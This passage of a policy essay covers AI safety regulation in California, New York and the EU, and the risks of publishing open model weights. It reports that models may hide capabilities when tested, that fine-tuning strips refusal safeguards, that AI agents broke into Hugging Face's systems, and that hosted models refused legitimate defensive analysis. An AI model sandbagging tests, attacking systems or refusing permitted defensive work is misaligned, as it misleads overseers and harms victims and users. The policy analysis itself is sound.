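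OpenAI opposed the bill on the same day, mainly because it was a state bill. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies should handle weapons risks because they have the expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision" of the bill.

Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports that he also read the letter as a concession that companies could comply. The argument for federal regulation is reasonable in principle, since a pandemic would cross state lines, but it justifies waiting only if Congress is likely to act. Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time.

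The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a letter in which Meta said there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety tests the bill required. Meta also called the bill's demands on developers who publish their models unrealistic. The company shared the goal of developing capable models safely, so it was objecting more to the tests than to the idea that AI could be dangerous.

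Investors went further. Anjney Midha was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies. In the June 2024 interview *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) described the concerns behind the bill as "entirely non-existent" and asked for "zero liability at the model layer", with penalties only for people who misuse models. In August the firm's chief legal officer added that federal law already makes it a crime to build biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks, and a16z (2024) concluded that the bill would bring little extra benefit. But those laws punish attackers and don't require developers to check whether their models would help one, and the threat of prison does little to deter someone willing to die in an attack.

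After the veto, Casado (2024), another partner at the firm, made the argument about evidence more carefully in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. He wanted new rules only where research had established a marginal risk, and thought that discussion of AI's marginal risks still rested on "research questions and hypotheticals". He recalled that many people had called GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, too dangerous to release, and said that far stronger models had since done little damage. His description was fair for much of the evidence in 2024, but it is out of date for cyberattacks, where even Sacks now compares one model to a weapon.

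Some elected Democrats shared the doubt. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote in a letter to Wiener, published by the committee's Democrats, that she saw little scientific evidence that models could cause mass casualties.

### The case for not waiting

Wiener answered that the kind of evidence his critics wanted might not exist until a disaster happened. "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen," he said, as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. An analysis for the California State Assembly acknowledged that the bill was about models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", which supporters saw as the reason to pass it early.

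Their public statements were mostly about timing. By one argument, timing matters because nobody can compensate for a catastrophe afterwards. If a court could make the victims whole, California would lose little by waiting for the first case.

This argument supports imposing some duties before harm occurs, but it does not show that SB 1047 contained the right ones. It best supports duties that burden developers little and keep options open, such as maintaining the ability to shut a model down. It gives weaker support to the yearly audits, whose value depended on standards that did not yet exist.

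### Newsom's veto message

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener on the main question, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe." He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and enforceable consequences. He also thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing, contrary to OpenAI's main argument.

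He had three objections to the bill itself. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. It applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a risky setting. And it was not based on an analysis of how AI's capabilities were developing.

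Wiener complained that, by this account, the bill both went too far and did not go far enough. In his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he also called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no empirical basis.

The objection about small models has some merit. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the $100 million minimum would have remained, so the law would still not have covered a cheap but dangerous model. The objection about basic functions is less convincing. A general-purpose model that summarises emails for one customer can help another plan an attack, and the developer cannot know in advance which customers will misuse it. Rules based on the setting in which a model is used work well for loans or medical diagnoses, but they are hard to apply to terrorists, who do not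 disclose how they will use it.

Newsom's later conduct also suggests that the size threshold was not decisive. The law he signed a year later uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations but requires less of the developers above it.

### What the working group concluded

Newsom asked a group of experts for the analysis he had found missing. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the group's leaders were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They published their final report on 17 June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill.

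The group defined evidence broadly, to include observed harms, modelling, simulations, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and the history of other industries. It reasoned that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode. This definition conflicts with the strictest version of the investors' argument, that a risk stays hypothetical until somebody suffers from it.

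The group mainly recommended transparency, because developers know far more about their models than the public does. Tobacco companies in a similar position had concealed what they knew about smoking. The group favoured public information about safety practices, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection, and a system for reporting incidents.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy warned that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm. It left open whether the people who predict the most extreme risks are right. If they are, it concluded, the consequences of doing nothing now would be extremely serious, and the chance to set good rules may not last.

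An analysis of the 2025 legislation, written for the California State Assembly, quoted the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, on the same dilemma: early measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be useless, while waiting for strong evidence could make the harm impossible to prevent. Disclosure is a natural compromise because it places little burden on developers if the danger is not real and produces evidence if it is. But it does not stop a company from releasing a model after honestly reporting a serious danger.

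### SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. SB 1047 set the damage threshold at half that amount and did not specify a number of casualties.

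The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, reduce that risk and protect their models from theft. They must publish a summary of their risk assessment with each new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only inside the company.

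Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. (Anthropic had asked for 15 days in its July 2024 letter.) Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A model that deceives its own developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers therefore do not have to report some near misses, although regulators could learn from them without anyone being hurt.

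Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold. The law does not require audits or the ability to shut a model down, and it does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also creates no new liability for catastrophes. California adopted the disclosure half of Anthropic's 2024 proposal without the liability that was meant to make companies take their own protocols seriously.

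New York and Illinois followed with laws of their own.

| Law | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days; fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
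| Illinois, SB 315 | Transparency from developers, in Amodei's description | Passed in early 2026 |

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, with fines of up to $10 million and $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. OpenAI continued to ask for one national standard. Its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* argued that consistent federal rules would help start-ups and keep the United States ahead of China.

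### Why Anthropic now asks for more

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. By June 2026 Amodei was asking for compulsory outside testing and a government power to block or reverse releases, with protection against political favouritism. His main new evidence is Mythos's cybersecurity capabilities, and he expects biological risks to follow.

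Amodei's best evidence that earlier rules would have missed their target is Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy. He writes that when the company gives itself a fixed list of requirements, those that matter little can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. A legislature may need years to revise its rules, whereas a company can revise its policy in a few weeks. Anthropic made much the same case in July 2024, before the bill was vetoed.

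Anthropic's later criticism of technical mandates fits early drafts of SB 1047 better than the bill that reached Newsom. The final version had no fixed list of technical requirements. It would have required developers to write their own protocols and review them every year, and in its August 2024 letter Anthropic counted it as an advantage that the details were "up to them". The later criticism is hard to reconcile with that letter.

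SB 1047 also named most of the right dangers. Weapons, cyberattacks and models acting without oversight correspond to three of the four risks that Amodei wants to test for in 2026. The bill came close to covering the fourth, automated research that speeds up the others, because each protocol had to explain how the developer's tests addressed the chance that someone could use a model to create another dangerous one. The bill might still have worked badly, because auditors could have spent their time on formalities and its definition of cyber harm covered only attacks on critical infrastructure. But its text gives little support to the idea that legislators in 2024 were focused on the wrong risks.

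In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic predicted serious misuse of AI within one to three years and thought that prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three. Amodei asked for binding rules 22 months later, so his change of position roughly follows a schedule that Anthropic had published before it knew how the technology would develop. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. That motive is possible, since a large developer can afford tests that a smaller rival can't, but the earlier letter makes it less likely that the company thought of the policy only once it was ahead.

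Amodei's account explains the source of the new evidence less well. Disclosure laws were supposed to reveal the risks so that legislators could write precise rules. SB 53 had been in force for only five months when he published the essay, and the case he relies on most is a model that Anthropic built. California learned about the danger because Anthropic created it and chose to warn people, which it could have done without the law.

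## The European Union's AI Act and its postponements

The European Union passed a law with binding duties for AI developers two years before Amodei asked for compulsory testing. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and many of its duties apply before a system reaches customers. In July 2026 the EU postponed a large part of them but kept those for the most capable models.

### Four levels of risk

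The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. It bans a few practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring and most systems that read employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems, such as tools for hiring, policing or border control, are legal, but before release their makers must manage the risks, keep logs, use suitable data and provide for human oversight. The rules are lighter for chatbots and deepfakes, which must be disclosed to people as AI. The Act sets no requirements for the remaining systems, which were estimated during its drafting to make up 85% of the total.

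These levels depend mostly on what a system is for, which is how Newsom thought California should regulate AI. General-purpose models have no single purpose, so the Act has separate rules for them, the strictest of which apply to models with "systemic risk". The legal text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread widely through the products that companies build on them. The effect on the market can come from a model's reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

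Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, the AI Act's definition of systemic risk sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage. The European Commission says that the models classed as posing systemic risk may change as the state of the art advances and society adapts. A model could therefore leave the category because newer models have overtaken it, without becoming any safer.

The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as amended in July 2026). The Commission can also designate a smaller model, so the Act avoids the gap that Newsom criticised in SB 1047.

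Article 55 requires developers to test these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and guard against attacks on the models and the computers that hold them.

### How the Code of Practice treats severity and irreversibility

Article 55 gives little detail on how to meet these duties. Independent experts therefore drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, and the rest must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

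The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code gives them six features to consider. One is that the harm would be "difficult or impossible to reverse" because repairing it would take extraordinary effort, money or time. Others are that the harm could happen faster than people can respond, or set off further harms. No single feature is essential, so a reversible harm may also qualify.

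The developer then estimates how probable and how severe each harm is, using either numbers or labels such as "moderate" or "critical". It also decides in advance which levels of capability it will accept, adds a safety margin, and may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The Code lets the developer make that judgement itself, without needing a regulator's approval. But before release the developer must send a report justifying its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and it must usually let outside evaluators test the model.

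The Code refers to the precautionary principle. Under the Code, developers should consider where current trends are leading even when the data are too poor for a full assessment, which is close to the weak form of the principle. They also should not release a model until they have found its risks acceptable. This rule is closer to the strong form because it puts the burden of proof on developers, although they also judge whether they have met it.

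Irreversibility matters again once something has gone wrong. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from the day the developer learns of its model's involvement:

| What the model led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
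| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The Code gives developers five times as long to report a death as to report permanent disruption of a power grid, so it treats harm that a whole society cannot undo as more urgent than a death. Signatories must also report the theft of a model even if it injures nobody, which SB 53 does not require.

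### Who signed, and why Meta refused

Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code of Practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists Anthropic. Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and, according to TechInformed, criticised the rest of the Code for "overreach". No Chinese company was on the first list.

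Meta refused to sign the Code. In Bloomberg's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The second complaint has some basis, since Article 55 requires developers to test their models but does not mention the outside evaluators that the Code usually requires. In making these objections, Kaplan did not deny that the models could be dangerous. Meta must still comply with the Act and prove by other means that it does.

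### The case for delay

In July 2025, 46 executives from companies including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. They argued that its complexity threatened European AI companies and other industries' ability to use AI at the scale needed to compete globally, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). Their letter, quoted in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*, said that a pause would allow for "reasonable implementation" and simpler rules. The US government was also critical, and Vice President JD Vance had attacked "excessive" European regulation that February. Mistral had signed the Code by 1 August, so at least one company that wanted a delay was willing to accept its safety duties.

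The Commission at first refused to delay the rules. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 4 July that "there is no stop the clock", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. In November the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. It said that the technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk rules were late, and it expected the changes to reduce compliance costs.

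Missing standards are a better reason for delay than competition with other countries. A company that does not know what counts as suitable data may spend money on the wrong precautions or keep a useful product off the market. But this argument is about the cost of complying and leaves out how much harm high-risk systems might do during the delay.

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* give the new dates.

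| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
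| High-risk systems in fields such as hiring, education and migration | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that make child abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The postponement could permanently exempt some systems. Under the Commission's guidance on the original dates, the rules cover a high-risk system already on the market when they start only if someone later modifies it significantly, with an exception for systems that public authorities use. If the same exemption applies from the new dates, a company that releases a hiring tool in 2027 may never have to make it meet the requirements.

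The new ban is closer to a reaction to harm. The Commission had already opened an investigation in January 2026 into X, Musk's social network, over sexually explicit images made with its AI tool, Grok. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act.

### What the Commission can do to a model

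As Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out while the amendments were still under negotiation, delaying the high-risk rules did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, since 2 August 2026 it has been able to:

- request information from a developer;
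- request access to a model in order to test it;
- require a developer to reduce a risk;
- impose fines;
- have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a €600 million fine, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

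The Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these are not enough. It has already used the mildest of those powers, the request for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. By early December the Commission did not appear to have fined a developer or ordered a model off the market.

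*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

It is doubtful that the Commission has enough staff to judge such a case. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, while the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100. The Commission may also receive information late. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of one incident from a company's blog post.

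### Suing after harm has occurred

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm from careless use of AI. The directive would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

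The EU has kept the revised Product Liability Directive, which it adopted in 2024. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products released after 9 December 2026. Constantin describes this as Europe choosing liability over an approval process, as Sacks recommends, but the EU has also kept the AI Act.

Liability under the directive is strict, so a claimant must prove only that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Outsiders can rarely explain why an AI model failed, so a court can order the developer to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption.

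The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless it is used only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses on their own, and only individuals can claim. The patient whose diagnosis reached an employer, the customer whom a bank wrongly refused a loan and a company that lost its systems in a cyberattack would all have to rely on other laws.

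Developers can also avoid paying if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can limit this defence. The victim may therefore get nothing if an AI model causes harm in a way that no expert could have foreseen.

The omnibus may have weakened liability too. Under the directive, a court must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The AI Act's high-risk requirements probably count as such rules. If so, people injured by a high-risk system will have to wait until December 2027 or later to rely on this presumption.

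### Whether the Act regulates guesses

Howell's objection that regulators can't manage a harm they can't describe has some merit for parts of the Act. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* gives examples of systemic risk that range from major accidents to the spread of false content. A developer can test whether a model helps people make weapons, but it would have to guess how much false content officials will tolerate.

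The objection is weaker against the duty to test, because a test replaces some of the guessing with evidence. The delay is also modest, as the Code suggests that at least 20 business days, or about a month, is enough for most evaluations. In the earlier example, where a test took a whole period, immediate release was better if people could undo more than a third of the harm. If each period lasts a year and the test takes a month, immediate release is better only if people can undo more than about 91% of the harm.

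That calculation assumes the test is accurate. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that some dangerous capabilities appear only after release, and that advanced models may recognise a test and hide what they can do. It calls for governments to intervene before companies develop the riskiest systems, because the consequences could be irreversible. These weaknesses in testing also make the Commission's power to withdraw a model after release more important.

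Supporters of early rules reply to the charge of guesswork that legislators can relax a duty that proves unnecessary, but some harms are irreversible. The omnibus supports the first claim, since the EU went from a proposal to a binding delay in eight months. But a rule stays in force until someone changes it. The experts who led the work on the safety chapter had assumed that its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and warned in July 2025 that the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law, but it was still 10²⁵ a year later. Companies also can't recover what they have already spent on compliance.

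The second part is convincing for a pandemic or for losing control of a model. It is less convincing for a hiring tool, because applicants can complain, the employer can correct the tool, and regulators can learn from the mistake, even if some applicants never get the job they deserved. The EU delayed the rules for hiring tools and kept those for the most advanced models, which roughly fits the theory of option value, although the Commission justified the delay by the missing standards. The delay is harder to defend for critical infrastructure and medical devices, where a failure can kill people. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists critical infrastructure among the fields whose rules now start in December 2027, and the rules for AI inside medical devices start eight months after that.

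## Published model weights that cannot be recalled

The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but the order would achieve little if the developer had already published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Thousands of people may have downloaded them by then, and no regulator knows where all the copies are. Publishing weights is the clearest example in AI of an irreversible decision, so people who want early rules think governments should judge the danger before publication. Others think the danger has so far been too small to justify limits on something so useful.

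### What a developer gives up by publishing

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban customers, repair failed safeguards and switch the model off. If the developer publishes the weights, people can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can do none of these things. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these options are "lost permanently" once the weights are published.

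Many safeguards also stop working. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can train the model further until it no longer refuses. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), removing the safeguards from one recent Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted more than 100,000 models derived from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models. The derived models would remain even if Alibaba deleted its originals.

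Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, but it does not always cause irreversible harm. A model that only translates menus would never need to be recalled. People can sometimes protect themselves even after a dangerous model is published. If criminals use it to break into a program, for example, the program's maker can fix the flaw. A society cannot protect itself against a new virus nearly as quickly, so publishing a model that helps with biology is riskier.

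In the earlier worked example, a system had a 5% chance of doing 300 of harm, and releasing it without a test was worth 4.5 because the company could withdraw it after one period. If the harm recurs for as long as the system is in use, a company that has published the weights can't prevent harm in the second period, and the release is worth −10. But openness can make a system more useful. If publishing raised the benefit from 10 per period to more than 17.25, it would be better than hosting, despite the extra harm.

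### The Commerce Department's decision to monitor

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a study of published weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published the result in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. ("Dual-use" means a model has both helpful and harmful uses.) The NTIA considered three policies: restricting the weights, monitoring the models while preparing to respond, and only promoting openness. It chose monitoring and recommended no restrictions "at this time".

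The NTIA's main test was marginal risk, which California's SB 1047 also used. If a search engine gives a criminal the same instructions as a model, restricting the model's weights prevents very little harm. The NTIA also weighed marginal benefits, and asked whether each danger called for rules specific to open models or for broader measures. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's view that measuring marginal risks and benefits is "extremely difficult", even for someone who could predict a model's performance perfectly.

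The government was to collect and evaluate evidence, then act if necessary, possibly by restricting access to some models. The NTIA acknowledged that its study offered "relatively little insight" into future releases and gave this as its reason for continued monitoring.

Under this plan, officials who discover that a published model is dangerous can stop similar releases, but copies of that model stay in circulation. To prevent the harm, they would have to recognise the danger before publication, either by testing the model itself or by seeing the same abilities in an earlier hosted model.

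US officials have sometimes tested open models only after publication. The Chinese developer Z.ai published its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released its findings 22 days later in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The White House's new voluntary framework reviews some hosted models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. If so, the government gets its earliest warnings about hosted models, which developers can still withdraw.

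### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

A developer can also investigate how dangerous a model could be before publishing its weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, released in August 2025. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this measure misses the main danger, since a determined attacker would alter the model first. They therefore built the most dangerous versions they could and kept them private.

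OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without damaging its other abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser and expert material, and another in cybersecurity, using 264 hacking puzzles.

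| | Biology version | Cybersecurity version |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with o3, OpenAI's hosted model | One point better on one internal test and worse on the others; about equal on outside tests | No better on any test |
| Compared with open models | Usually the best, by small margins; 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 on outside tests | Not compared |
| Absolute ability | Worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Could not complete any attack on a simulated network without hints |

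OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", its label for a model that could, for example, give beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reached the same conclusion about the altered versions of gpt-oss. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the three other open models compared (DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3) already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss.

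The results support the NTIA's decision in hindsight. A year after its study, a leading developer using its best methods could not make its own open model very dangerous. The comparison with other open models was also cautious. Wallace and colleagues probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because they did not give the other models the same extra training.

The study is weaker as a guarantee of safety because its training data were limited and most of its tests measured harmless skills that resemble dangerous ones. OpenAI also used 2025 methods, and anyone who kept the weights can apply better ones later. That matters less if stronger open models are available by then, since an attacker would probably choose one of those.

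Wallace and colleagues also identify a flaw in relying on marginal risk alone: each release may add only a little to what is already public, but the additions accumulate. If ten releases in a row were each 5% more capable than the one before, each would look harmless by comparison, yet the last would be 63% more capable than the model the series started from. They therefore recommend judging absolute risk as well. They also thought even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

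### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves its dangerous knowledge in place. A developer could instead remove the relevant documents before training, so that the model never learns what they contain. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text related to biological threats. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, then tried to teach the removed material to those trained on the filtered data.

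The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such training on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, and were the most resistant in all but one comparison. Retraining them on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the dangerous knowledge either, though the same retraining can weaken some other safeguards.

Filtering has limits. Attacks that interfere with a model's internal calculations were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, although combining filtering with other safeguards helped. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information that a user supplies or that it finds with a search tool. The models tested were small by 2026 standards. Filtering looks less promising for cybersecurity, because understanding how programs work already provides much of the knowledge needed to attack them.

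OpenAI had less success. It roughly halved several sets of biology-related data when training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. The two results are compatible because a model can learn a fact from half the documents that contain it. They suggest that a developer must remove nearly all the relevant data before training starts.

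### The case for publishing weights

Open models have large benefits, and AISI describes several despite its worries about the risks. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Users can adapt the model to a special task, and no supplier can change it or take it away. Researchers can examine it directly instead of having to trust what the developer's staff report, and some of AISI's own safety research requires access to weights.

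Open models are also cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Anthropic's hosted Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. According to the NTIA's fact sheet (2024), small companies, nonprofit groups and individuals can build on published weights even if they can't afford to train a model themselves.

Openness also limits the power of the largest developers. When Anthropic judged its model Mythos too dangerous for general release and gave access to selected defenders, it decided who could use the model to protect themselves. Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that Z.ai objected, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai and Anthropic each have a commercial interest in their own position.

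The best example comes from Hugging Face, an American company that runs the main public library of AI models. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into its systems. The company wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, which meant giving the model real attack commands. It first tried hosted models from leading developers, but they blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

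Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which kept the stolen passwords and other attack data inside the company. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the analysis took hours, when such work would usually take days. Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026) points out that an American company needed a Chinese model to defend itself against American ones.

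Developers of hosted models could solve part of this problem by giving approved defenders a model that refuses less. But a company under attack may not have time to apply for access, and it would still have to send its data elsewhere. Hugging Face therefore advises others to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, though it says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Hugging Face also did not need the most capable model available. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, a hosted model four months older. The case is therefore strong evidence for having good open models, but weaker evidence for publishing the most dangerous ones.

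Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. Both may be right about different organisations, because Hugging Face has engineers who can set up a large model over a weekend and most hospitals don't.

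### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. Smalley (2026) says in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, were using such models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairs found that companies chose the models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones.

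They compare the trend with the spread of telephone network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee considers AI models harder to deal with, because people can rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

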